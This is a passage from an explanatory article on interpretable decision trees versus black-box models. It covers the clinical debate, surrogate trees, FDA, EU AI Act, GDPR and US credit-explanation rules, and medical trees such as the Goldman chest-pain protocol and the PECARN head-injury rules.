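The main opposing view is that doctors need proof that a model works more than they need to know how it works. Grote traces this position to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Alex John London. London argues that medicine has often developed effective treatments long before anyone understood them, and that plausible explanations of why a treatment works have often been wrong. He concludes that hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomized trial, and that its opacity does not matter if it passes. Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors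 also hold that careful validation matters more than explanation.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Writers who agree with London that it doesn't point out that doctors prescribe acetaminophen, metformin and many antidepressants, and perform gastric bypass surgery, without fully understanding how these treatments work.

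London also stresses the harm that choosing a less accurate model can do. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A black box with a sensitivity of 85% finds 425 of them, and a tree with a sensitivity of 80% finds 400. If both raise the same number of false alarms, choosing the tree for its readability means missing 25 more patients, who might not agree with that choice.

Grote replies that a drug's effects carry over to new settings more reliably than a model's performance. Doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect outside the trial if the trial included people like their patients. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because that hospital labels its data differently or uses different equipment. Grote cites a model for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from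 a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. He adds that good average performance does not show that a model is right about a particular patient.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that an explanation would not solve this problem. A doctor can compare a patient's age and ethnicity with those of people in the training data without knowing how the model works, and a reasonable-looking explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. They also argue that the best interpretable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. This is true of the best possible models, but developers only have the models their programs can find in limited data, and among these a simpler model sometimes does better.

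The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. London defends such a model because it correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, which was intensive for patients with asthma. The model would therefore pass a test on past records, including records from other hospitals that treat asthma in the same way. A randomized trial could reveal the danger, but only after some patients with asthma had received less care. A doctor who read the same pattern in a tree could object before any trial began, so reading a model can reveal a type of error that tests on past records miss.

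London's argument therefore refutes the claim that doctors should never use a model they cannot follow, but it is not a reason to prefer a black box to a tree that has passed the same tests with equal results.

### What clinicians say they want

Surveys of clinicians seem to support both sides. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. Of these, 45 (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. The same number, 45, also agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk.

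For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its conclusion, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because staff were already "overwhelmed with so many things". A few wanted explanations, to learn the algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients. The researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm, so they had no obvious motive to play down the demand for one.

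The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. The Emory survey asked whether understanding increases trust, but not what clinicians would give up for that understanding. The ECG interviews asked about this trade-off, but on the condition that accuracy was guaranteed, which no hospital can promise. Most of the clinicians interviewed distrusted the ECG software they already had, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". A doctor can also check an ECG reading against the trace, but there is no such trace for a prediction of death within 30 days.

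When Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts, seven preferred a version with a fuller rationale and a link to the study behind the recommendation. Here "explanation" meant evidence that the advice works, which is closer to what London asks for than an account of the model's workings. The preferences are only a rough guide, because the clinicians were volunteers from one health system, the alerts were invented, and the paired alerts differed in several ways at once. Neither study asked about decision trees.

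People also need some knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation. For *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim interviewed 17 professionals from healthcare, finance, retail, consulting and nonprofit organizations. Nonprofit staff who wanted to predict which regions had the most girls out of school saw little use in an explanation, because they had never made such predictions and could not have spotted a mistake. Two physicians described false warnings from a sensor that someone had knocked off a patient. They expected an explanation to help staff notice this kind of error, much as Rudin expects of a simple model.

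### Surrogate trees as a middle course

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate a black-box model. The hospital still uses the black box for predictions and uses the tree to study what the black box does. Because the tree is trained on the black box's predictions instead of patients' real outcomes, it also learns the black box's mistakes.

This has one large advantage. Real outcomes are scarce, but a black box will produce as many predictions as anyone asks for. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use this to overcome the shortage of data in the lower parts of a tree. With 404 training patients and 32 leaves, an average leaf would contain about 13 patients, too few for choosing a further split reliably. Their program creates new patients instead:

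1. It studies the real patients and fits a statistical description of them, made up of several overlapping clusters.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, it draws 1,000 invented patients who meet all the conditions on the route to that leaf, such as "over 50" and "high cholesterol", and runs the black box on each one.
4. It finds the question that most reduces the Gini impurity of those predictions, as CART does with real outcomes.
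5. It splits the leaf with the largest reduction, and repeats the last three steps until the tree reaches its permitted size.

The third step is the important one. An earlier method, Breiman and Nong Shang's "born again trees", drew invented patients from the whole population and discarded those who did not reach the leaf. If only one patient in 500 reaches it, the program has to draw about 500,000 to keep 1,000. Bastani and colleagues draw only patients who reach the leaf. To do this, they assume that the variables are independent within each cluster, so some of the invented patients may have combinations of features that are rare or absent in real life.

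They prove that with enough invented patients the result approaches the tree that greedy learning would build from unlimited data. This removes the errors caused by small samples, but it does not make a small tree equal to the black box. If every variable is yes-or-no, a tree that can split on every variable could copy any model exactly. With hundreds of variables, though, that tree would be too large for anyone to read, and users in their studies struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

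The same black box can also yield different surrogate trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one black box and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 invented patients per question, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical. With 20,000 patients, the share rose to 67%, compared with 25% for the born-again method.

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate imitates the black box on cases not used to build the surrogate. In its simplest form, it is the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. Accuracy, by contrast, compares predictions with real outcomes. In one test on 97 men with prostate cancer, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree extracted from a random forest imitated it closely, with an F1 score of 0.900, but the forest scored only 0.749 against the real outcomes.

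### The diabetes example

The main example in both papers is a random forest that predicts type 2 diabetes from electronic records. The fuller paper used 578 patients from one healthcare provider and 382 variables, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory tests. The forest had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a rule list (a chain of if-then rules), 0.79 for a simple regression model and 0.70 for an ordinary decision tree. Only about 20 of the 174 test patients had diabetes, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

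Bastani and colleagues then gave 46 graduate students with some background in machine learning or data science two summaries of the forest (an extracted tree and a rule list) and asked five matching questions about each. The students answered significantly more questions correctly with the tree, although it was much larger. Their biggest problem with the rule list was knowing when to stop. One question required students to see that only the first three rules applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. The study shows that technically trained people can read such a tree, but the students did not have to judge whether the forest was any good.

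Before showing three physicians a decision tree for diabetes risk, Bastani and colleagues described the data and the aim, which was to choose patients for preventive care. The physicians found the approach reasonable. One branch of the tree labeled patients over 50 with high cholesterol and no recent medical examination before surgery "high risk", unless they also had a nail fungus, abdominal pain, blood in the urine or a prescription for arthritis, in which case it labeled them "low risk". This surprised the physicians because more illness usually means a higher risk of diabetes, and nail fungus is more common in people with diabetes.

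The physicians suggested that patients with these extra diagnoses had been seeing a doctor, who had probably noticed their risk and told them how to reduce it. Patients with no other diagnoses might not have seen a doctor. Bastani and colleagues checked this on 9,370 patients from 375 other providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients with no visits in the past year than in patients with one visit. This fits the physicians' explanation, although people who don't see a doctor may differ in other ways too. If a hospital had used the forest to allocate preventive care, it might have withdrawn that care from people whose risk was low only because they were receiving it.

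The tree was useful here because it showed a pattern within a subgroup. None of the variables in this branch were in the top 40 of a standard ranking of the forest's most influential variables. The tree also revealed differences between providers. A diagnosis of "impaired fasting glucose", an early warning of diabetes, appeared in the records of 1% of patients at the first provider and 10% at the second. A model that relied on this diagnosis could fail when moved from one provider to the other, which is the danger Grote describes.

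Bastani and colleagues also confirmed that the strange pattern was present in the data and in the forest, not just in the surrogate. Without this check, the physicians might have been criticizing a pattern that the forest did not have.

### How a 90% faithful surrogate can mislead

Bastani and colleagues hope that experts who approve a faithful tree can then use the black box with some confidence. This is a riskier use of a surrogate than looking for suspicious patterns, because a problem in the black box may be missing from the tree. A high fidelity figure gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a black box and its surrogate each classify the same 1,000 patients:

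| | Black box: high risk | Black box: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: high risk | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Surrogate: low risk | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The surrogate tree and the black box agree on 900 of 1,000 patients, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. But a tree that labeled everyone "low risk" would agree with the black box on 850. Doctors most need to understand the predictions for the 150 patients whom the black box rates as high risk, and the surrogate labels 60 of them (40%) as low risk.

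One of the 60 might be a woman of 58 whom the black box rates as high risk because of a combination of laboratory results. The surrogate tree doesn't use those results, so it places her in a leaf for patients over 50 with normal cholesterol and labels her "low risk". A doctor who has only the surrogate on a card could send her home. If the doctor also sees the black box's rating, they will at least notice the conflict, though the surrogate doesn't explain why the rating is high.

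An error that is harder to notice can occur among the 90 patients whom both models rate as high risk. Suppose one of them smokes, and the surrogate's last split is on smoking. The doctor tells him that the model will rate him as low risk if he quits. But the black box may rate him as high risk because of his kidney function, and its prediction may not change when he quits. Because the two labels match, this patient counts as a success in the fidelity figure, and the doctor gets no warning of the error.

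The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If 60 of the 100 disagreements fall among 80 patients with kidney disease, the surrogate agrees with the black box for only 25% of that group and for almost 96% of everyone else. Developers can check for this by reporting fidelity separately for each group and each label.

### A surrogate for choosing heart-failure drugs

Santana and colleagues went further than Bastani and colleagues by proposing surrogate trees as bedside rules. They studied a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood with each beat. Trials of drugs for this condition have mostly found no average benefit. Using data from four trials, the researchers built a model for each drug that predicts how much a patient would gain from it compared with a placebo. Each model combines many weighted variables, so they trained a tree of depth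 three to imitate it.

The tree for spironolactone, a drug that removes excess fluid, first splits patients by whether they have diabetes. It predicts some benefit for all patients without diabetes and harm for those with it. The four trees agreed with their models on whether predicted benefit was high or low for 77.6% to 82.3% of patients, so roughly one patient in five would get a different answer from the tree than from the model. If the line between high and low is the median, as in the rest of the study, guessing would agree with the model about 50% of the time. These figures seem to come from the patients whose predictions the program used to build the trees, so agreement for new patients is probably lower.

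A single patient can show how the tree differs from its model. The tree predicts the worst result for people who take diabetes tablets and have a creatinine clearance of 71.9 mL/min or less, a sign of reduced kidney function. In the model, a clearance below 30 increases the predicted benefit of spironolactone. A patient who takes diabetes tablets and has a clearance of 25 would therefore land in the worst leaf partly because of a measurement that raises the drug's predicted benefit in the model. The split probably stands in for other signs of poor kidney function, such as high blood urea, which the model counts against the drug.

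The underlying models are also weak. In cross-validation, the spironolactone model explained 27% of the variation in patients' outcomes, and the other three explained 6% to 7%. For sildenafil, the difference in benefit between patients predicted to gain more and those predicted to gain less may have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The sildenafil tree still agreed with its model for 80.6% of patients, but this fidelity doesn't measure whether the model's predictions are correct.

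Some of the professionals whom Bastani and colleagues interviewed suggested discarding the black box and using the extracted tree on its own for decisions that they would have to justify to legal authorities. The tree's fidelity to the black box would then no longer matter. Using the heart-failure trees this way would mean comparing the drug with the placebo among the patients whom each tree selects, preferably in a new trial. Santana and colleagues made that comparison within their existing trials for the groups that the full models selected, and they say that their findings still need testing in new patients.

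## What do laws and regulators ask for, and does a tree supply it?

None of the main US and EU rules on explaining automated decisions requires a decision tree or any other particular type of model. They stop well short of Rudin's proposal to forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model is about as accurate. Under these rules, the doctor who receives a recommendation, the organization that runs the system, and the applicant whom a bank turns down are each entitled to certain information. A small tree supplies part of that information by itself, and the rest has to come from documents about the tree.

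### Can a doctor review the basis of the advice?

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some software for health professionals in 2016, and the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Makers of software outside the exemption may need FDA clearance to sell it.

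Exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result. It must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that nobody relies primarily on the software.

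The last condition comes closest to requiring interpretability. The FDA recommends several kinds of information that would satisfy it. The table applies those recommendations to the heart-attack tree, supposing that a hospital turned the tree into software.

| What the professional should get | What the tree shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The intended users and patients | Nothing | That the tree is for people who have just had a heart attack |
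| The inputs, and how to obtain them | The three inputs | How often to measure blood pressure |
| How the developers built and tested the model | Nothing | The 215 patients from one center, and any results in new patients |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing data | The patient's route | Whether a gap in the overnight readings hid a low one |

The FDA adds that it helps a professional to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". A tree shows this very well, because the patient's route through it is that logic. This doesn't hold for a surrogate tree, because a different model made the prediction.

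One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails the last condition for three reasons. Doctors cannot tell which items in the patient's record the program uses. They lack details of the development and test data, such as the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity. They also cannot see which variables influenced the advice. Replacing the program with a small tree would remove the first and third objections but not the second. The FDA mentions machine learning as a possible basis for recommendations and allows other ways of meeting the condition, so a well-documented black box might pass.

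Readability does not help when a decision is urgent. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases under time pressure. Its examples include software that identifies possible heart attacks from ECG reports and enzyme results, and software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger center.

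A doctor can check three questions in ten seconds, but that is only enough time to confirm that the software followed the tree, not to judge whether 215 patients from one center are a good basis for treating the current patient. The speed of the check is therefore a weaker objection to the urgency test than the statute's wording of the condition, which does not mention urgency. Critics similarly argued that the 2022 version of the guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary. The 2026 version keeps the urgency test.

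The heart-attack tree would probably also count as a device because its first question uses the lowest blood pressure over 24 hours. The FDA treats repeated readings from a monitoring system as a "pattern", and software that analyzes a pattern, such as hourly pulse and oxygen readings, fails the first condition. The question about heart rhythm is acceptable if a doctor enters the answer, but not if the software reads the ECG trace. The guidance covers only software, so it would not apply to the same three questions on a printed card.

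### Which trees does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the Act is not meant to cover systems that run on rules defined solely by people. A flowchart written by a hospital committee is therefore outside the Act even when a computer runs it, while a tree learned from records is probably covered, even if the two look identical. A tree with questions written by experts and selected by a program, like Breiman's chlorine detector, is probably covered too, because a program helped define its rules.

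A decision tree is unlikely to fall outside the EU AI Act just because it is simple. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the Act covers even logistic regression when it helps decide, for example, who is eligible for public assistance. The same reasoning would apply to a learned tree with three splits.

The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. One group consists of uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Another consists of products under Annex I, including medical devices, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and these dates are now in force:

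| Article | Whom it serves | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organization using the system | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | The staff supervising it | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 86, explanation of decisions | The person affected | August 2, 2026 | Does not apply |

Systems in service before the 2027 and 2028 dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that introduced a decision tree for credit decisions in November 2027 and never redesigned it could stay outside the Act's high-risk rules.

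### Transparency and human oversight

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the organizations that use the system. A small tree easily meets this requirement if its questions are meaningful to the reader. The article doesn't require a particular kind of model, since it calls only for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency".

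Article 13 also requires instructions for use that cover the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and the foreseeable risks. A tree does not contain this information. Where appropriate, the maker must also describe the data and the system's performance for particular groups. A tree that does not use ethnicity does not show whether it makes more mistakes for one ethnic group than another. To find out, the maker needs the ethnicity of the people in the test data. The 2026 regulation allows more organizations to use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards.

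Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supervising staff must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, stay aware of automation bias, and "correctly interpret" the output. Staff could follow a tree's questions correctly and still misinterpret its output. In the heart-attack tree, "high risk" does not necessarily mean that death is likely, so the hospital would also have to give staff the leaf probabilities.

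Trees make it easier for staff to notice when something has gone wrong. In a tree with only four leaves, a hospital can compare the death rate in each leaf with the rate in the training data. If 30% of the training patients in a leaf died but only 15% of the next 200 patients do, staff know which group to investigate. But staff still need training to be aware of automation bias, and a clear path through the tree could even make a wrong label more convincing.

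### What can a refused applicant learn?

Suppose a lender uses this invented tree:

1. Has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past year? If so, refuse.
2. If not, would the repayments take more than 35% of the applicant's income? If not, accept.
3. If so, has the applicant been in the same job for at least two years? If so, accept; if not, refuse.

Anna has missed no payments, but the loan repayments would take 38% of her income and she has been in her job for 14 months, so the lender refuses her.

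*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people in Anna's position a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Her route through the tree shows the main elements but not the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled the tree.

Probably no one can use this right yet. Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date under *Article 113*. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and systems already in service by then are largely exempt.

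Anna may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Advocate General, who advises the EU Court of Justice, took this to include the method and "the reasons for a certain result", according to a commentary from the research program AlgoSoc.

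In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

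Anna's three answers would probably meet this standard, but a printout of a tree with 1,024 leaves would not. Her lender can also tell her that she would have got a different result with a smaller loan that brought the repayments down to 35% of her income, or with ten more months in her job. For other applicants, the route through the tree is a poor guide to what would change the result. Ben has missed a payment, so the tree refuses him after one question. His repayments would also take 60% of his income, and he started his job three months ago. If the lender truthfully told him only about the missed payment, he might wait a year until it no longer counted and still be refused. To give him useful advice, the lender has to trace the routes he did not take.

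US law requires less. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be "specific" and include the principal ones, so saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. Anna's notice could simply name her repayments relative to income and her length of employment. The lender need not explain how or why these counted against her, so a tree that shows the exact cut-offs provides more than the rule requires. A lender that took its reasons from a surrogate tree could break the rule by naming a factor that the real model had not used.

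Anna might still ask why the limit is 35% and not 40%. The tree doesn't show the reason, which may be only that a program found that 35% best separated past borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. The tree also doesn't show whether the lender used an outdated income figure, or whether the past borrowers resembled Anna. Someone who had just arrived from abroad and had never had a loan could truthfully answer "no" to the question about missed payments, but the answer would carry little information about them.

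*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer group BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Anna's route through the tree is enough for her to challenge a wrong fact, such as the date she started her job. To challenge the cut-off itself, she would need evidence about the tree's accuracy and data, which Article 13 gives to the lender, not to her.

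### Legally protected data in published trees

A tree also shows which personal data it uses, and privacy law restricts many kinds of such data. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, measured how often published tree models use restricted data. They collected 19,405 records of research papers in 12 sectors and used language models to screen the titles and abstracts. This left 596 papers whose abstracts named a tree model's inputs, or predictors, with 1,749 distinct predictors in total.

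The language models sorted the predictors into categories. The largest specific categories were health (278), behavior (210), the environment (184) and data about children (179). Another 598 predictors went into "other". About half of the predictors (886) were in categories that describe people, such as health, finances or location.

The program then compared the predictors with passages from 13 EU and US privacy frameworks, including the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It marked 2,329 pairs, with high confidence, as cases where a law covered a predictor. The researchers checked 1,000 sampled records by hand to estimate the error rate at each of the five stages. Multiplying the five precision estimates gave 0.415, so they reduced the total to about 967 pairs. More than half were in healthcare.

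This figure counts pairs of a predictor and a law, so one diagnosis can appear four times, under the GDPR, HIPAA and two other health frameworks. The correction removes false matches but doesn't add missed ones, and the program missed any predictor that a paper's abstract left out. The breakdown by sector and law is less reliable. Its counts are labeled as adjusted, but four laws in healthcare alone account for 1,119 pairs, more than the adjusted total for all sectors and laws.

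New privacy laws had no clear immediate effect on the number of regulated predictors per paper. In the year marking each law's arrival, the number was 6% higher than the earlier trend implied, with a margin of error from 11% lower to 25% higher. It then fell by about 4% a year, which was not clearly different from the trend before the law.

A "regulated" predictor can be lawful to use. Hospitals may use diagnoses to treat patients, for example. The study's categories come from privacy law, not from laws against discrimination, so it cannot show how many trees treat people differently by race or sex. It does show that developers who publish a tree often have to consider privacy as well as transparency. Researchers have developed ways to hide sensitive rules in a tree, but patients and auditors cannot check the hidden rules.

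## Where has medicine used decision trees?

Doctors had decision trees learned from data decades before the FDA or the EU wrote rules about them. The best-known ones help emergency doctors decide whether a patient needs a scan or should be admitted to hospital. Others sort patients into risk groups, and optimal trees now estimate the risks of emergency surgery and of waiting for a liver transplant. Researchers also build trees to identify who would benefit from a treatment, which is harder than predicting who will fall ill.

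### Chest pain and the coronary care unit

Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are not having a heart attack. In the 1980s, doctors had to decide which patients to send to the coronary care unit, where beds were expensive. Lee Goldman's group reported a first version of a decision tree for this choice in 1982. Goldman, Cook and colleagues built the final version from the records of 1,379 patients at two hospitals, then tested it on 4,770 patients at six hospitals (*A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*, 1988).

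Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for Evaluating Patients with Chest Pain in the Emergency Department* sets out the whole tree, which has 13 splits, 14 leaves and a depth of eight. The first question is whether the ECG shows signs of heart damage (ST elevation or Q waves) that are not known to be old. If it does, the patient goes to the unit, and 75% of the patients in that leaf had a heart attack. Heart attack rates in the other leaves range from 1% to 26%, and the threshold for admission is 7%.

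For example, a 52-year-old man has no history of heart disease, and his chest pain began three hours ago. His ECG shows none of those signs. The pain spreads to his left arm, but not to his back, abdomen or legs. Pressing on his chest does not bring it on, and he does not describe it as stabbing. After eight answers he reaches a leaf with a 17% rate of heart attack, so the tree assigns him to the unit. If he had described the pain as stabbing, he would have reached a leaf with a 2% rate and would not have been assigned to the unit.

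Because the tree is readable, a doctor can find odd places in it. Suppose a man of 38 has new ECG changes that suggest poor blood flow but fall short of the signs in the first question. If his pain stays in his chest, the next question is about those changes, and his answer leads to admission, since 26% of such patients had a heart attack. If the pain spreads to his left arm, the next question is his age. Because he is under 40, he reaches a leaf labeled "non-MI" (no heart attack) without any use of the ECG changes. Most doctors would find pain that spreads to the arm more worrying. The 2% heart attack rate in his leaf is an average over everyone who reached it, and probably few of them had an ECG like his. Another leaf has a rate of 8%, above the threshold for admission, but is also labeled "non-MI". The designers may have fixed the labels before they included the test patients in the rates.

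In the six-hospital test, the tree detected heart attacks about as well as the doctors did, with a sensitivity of 88.0% against their 87.8%. Its specificity was higher, at 74% against 71%, so of every 100 patients without a heart attack, the tree would have sent 26 to the unit, while the doctors sent 29. Goldman and colleagues calculated that following the tree would have cut these unnecessary admissions by 11.5%. They also wrote that nobody should use it to override careful clinical judgment, and that only further study could show whether doctors do better with it. Later trials examined that question.

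Eleven years later, in *The Goldman algorithm revisited*, Qamar, McPherson and colleagues tested the tree at a community hospital in Connecticut. Of 200 patients admitted with a suspected heart attack, 137 had one, and the tree identified all 137. It gave a negative answer for 33 of the others, so the researchers concluded that it could have prevented 16.5% of these admissions. That figure doesn't account for other patients the tree would have sent to the unit. Among 762 patients with chest pain and a different admitting diagnosis, 27 turned out to have a heart attack, and the tree identified 23 of them. Sending those 23 to the unit would have been the right decision, but they would have filled most of the 33 beds saved, even before counting any false alarms. The researchers also collected the findings for the 200 patients up to 24 hours after admission, when an ECG may show more than it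 did on arrival.

Qamar and colleagues noted that hospitals had not widely adopted computer-generated protocols of this kind. The tree also dates from before blood tests for heart damage were readily available, and Medical Algorithms suggests it mainly for places that lack them.

### Head injuries in children

A CT scan can find bleeding inside a child's skull, but its radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer. In *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009) tried to identify children who could safely go without a scan. They enrolled 42,412 children who had arrived at 25 North American emergency departments within 24 hours of a head injury and scored 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness with a maximum of 15. Doctors scanned 35.3% of them. Only 376 of all the children enrolled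 (0.9%) had a clinically important injury, defined as one that led to death, neurosurgery, a breathing tube for more than 24 hours or at least two nights in hospital.

The network behind the study is the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network, so doctors know the results as the PECARN rules. According to Rowe, Wiesendanger and colleagues (2020), in *Derivation and Validation of a Simplified Clinical Prediction Rule for Identifying Children*, the researchers used Breiman's greedy algorithm. They built one tree for children under two, who cannot describe a headache, and another for older children. Each has six questions:

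| Under 2 years | 2 years and older |
|---|---|
| Altered mental status? | Altered mental status? |
| Skull fracture that the doctor can feel? | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull? |
| Unconscious for 5 seconds or more? | Any loss of consciousness? |
| Severe type of accident? | Severe type of accident? |
| Swelling on the scalp, other than the forehead? | Vomiting? |
| Acting abnormally, according to the parents? | Severe headache? |

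A child is at very low risk only if the answer to all six questions is no.

Suppose a boy of six falls four feet from a climbing frame. He is alert, did not pass out, and has no severe headache or sign of a fracture. The fall does not count as severe because the limit at his age is five feet. If he had no other warning signs, he would be at very low risk, and the doctor could send him home without a scan. In the test sample, only 2 of the 3,800 older children in this group had an important injury.

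But the boy vomited on the way to hospital, which takes him out of the low-risk group. Of the 2,611 older children in the test sample who were outside that group, 61 (2.3%) had an important injury. The published flowchart recommends a scan for children with altered mental status or signs of a skull fracture. For a child like this boy, it leaves the doctor to choose between a scan and a few hours of observation, taking into account whether vomiting is the only sign, whether he gets worse and what his parents prefer. If he had been 18 months old, the fall alone would have taken him out of the low-risk group, since the limit for children under two is three feet.

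Children on the same "scan" branch can have quite different risks. In PECARN's follow-up, *Not all kids with AMS after head trauma need a CT*, altered mental status was the only risk factor in 1,245 children. Of these, 17 (1.4%) had an important injury and none needed neurosurgery. The injury rate was 1.2% among children with a full coma score but another sign of altered mental status, such as slow responses, and 3.5% among those with a score of 14 and another sign. The 3.5% figure is rough because it comes from only four injured children, but the results support watching some of these children before deciding whether to scan them.

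### How well the PECARN rules have held up

Kuppermann and colleagues kept back about a fifth of the children to test the rules. The rule for children under two caught all 25 important injuries, and the rule for older children caught 61 of 63. Neither missed a child who needed neurosurgery. But with only 25 injuries in the younger group, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 86%. Among the children whom doctors had scanned, about a fifth of the older ones and a quarter of the younger ones were in the low-risk groups and could have skipped the scan.

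The rules catch nearly every injury but produce many false alarms. The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* give a specificity of 53.7% for the younger children and 58.2% for the older ones. Only about 2% of the children whom the rules did not place at very low risk had an important injury. This trade-off is sensible when the alternative is a missed brain injury, but it makes the rules a poor way to decide that a child needs a scan, even though they are good for ruling one out.

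The largest later test by the same network included 19,999 children at six sites. According to NICHD's *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from the US child health institute that funded the study, the rules identified all 42 important injuries in children under two and 168 of 170 in older children. The summary also gives counts of 2,940 younger and 6,015 older children without such injuries whom the rules correctly identified. These counts make sense if they refer to the children in the low-risk groups, which would mean the rules correctly cleared about 52% of the younger children without important injuries and 42% of the older ones. The summary instead gives the share as nearly 100%, which can't be right because about 5,600 younger and 14,200 older children had no important injuries.

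NEJM Journal Watch reports that PECARN did best in a comparison of three head-injury rules in 20,000 children at ten emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand. Doctors there scanned only 10% of the children, against 35% in the original study, so the rules could prevent far fewer scans. They could even increase scanning several-fold if doctors scanned every child outside the low-risk group.

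Rowe and colleagues asked whether newer methods could improve on PECARN. Using the same network's data, they trained logistic regression, a CART tree, a random forest and a boosted model (a sequence of trees that each concentrate on the previous ones' errors). None did better than assuming that no child was injured. For children with a full coma score and no sign of a fracture, all four models labeled all 13,557 test children uninjured. This was correct for 99.5% of them but missed all 65 injuries. The result is little help in judging PECARN, because its designers accepted thousands of false alarms to avoid such misses. Rowe and colleagues recommended a simpler low-risk group of all children with a full coma score and no sign of a fracture. But 0.48% of those children had an important injury, compared with 2 in 4,976, or 0.04%, in PECARN's low-risk groups. They also made the fairer criticism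 that many of the lowest-risk leaves in the original trees held fewer than 0.1% of the children.

Hospitals have adopted the PECARN questions, sometimes with changes. A flowchart from Starship, the children's hospital in Auckland, adapts its risk factors from the 2009 study and also applies them to children who arrive 24 to 72 hours after the injury with a full coma score. The original study enrolled only children seen within 24 hours, so this extension needs other evidence.

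### Trees that doctors know as lists

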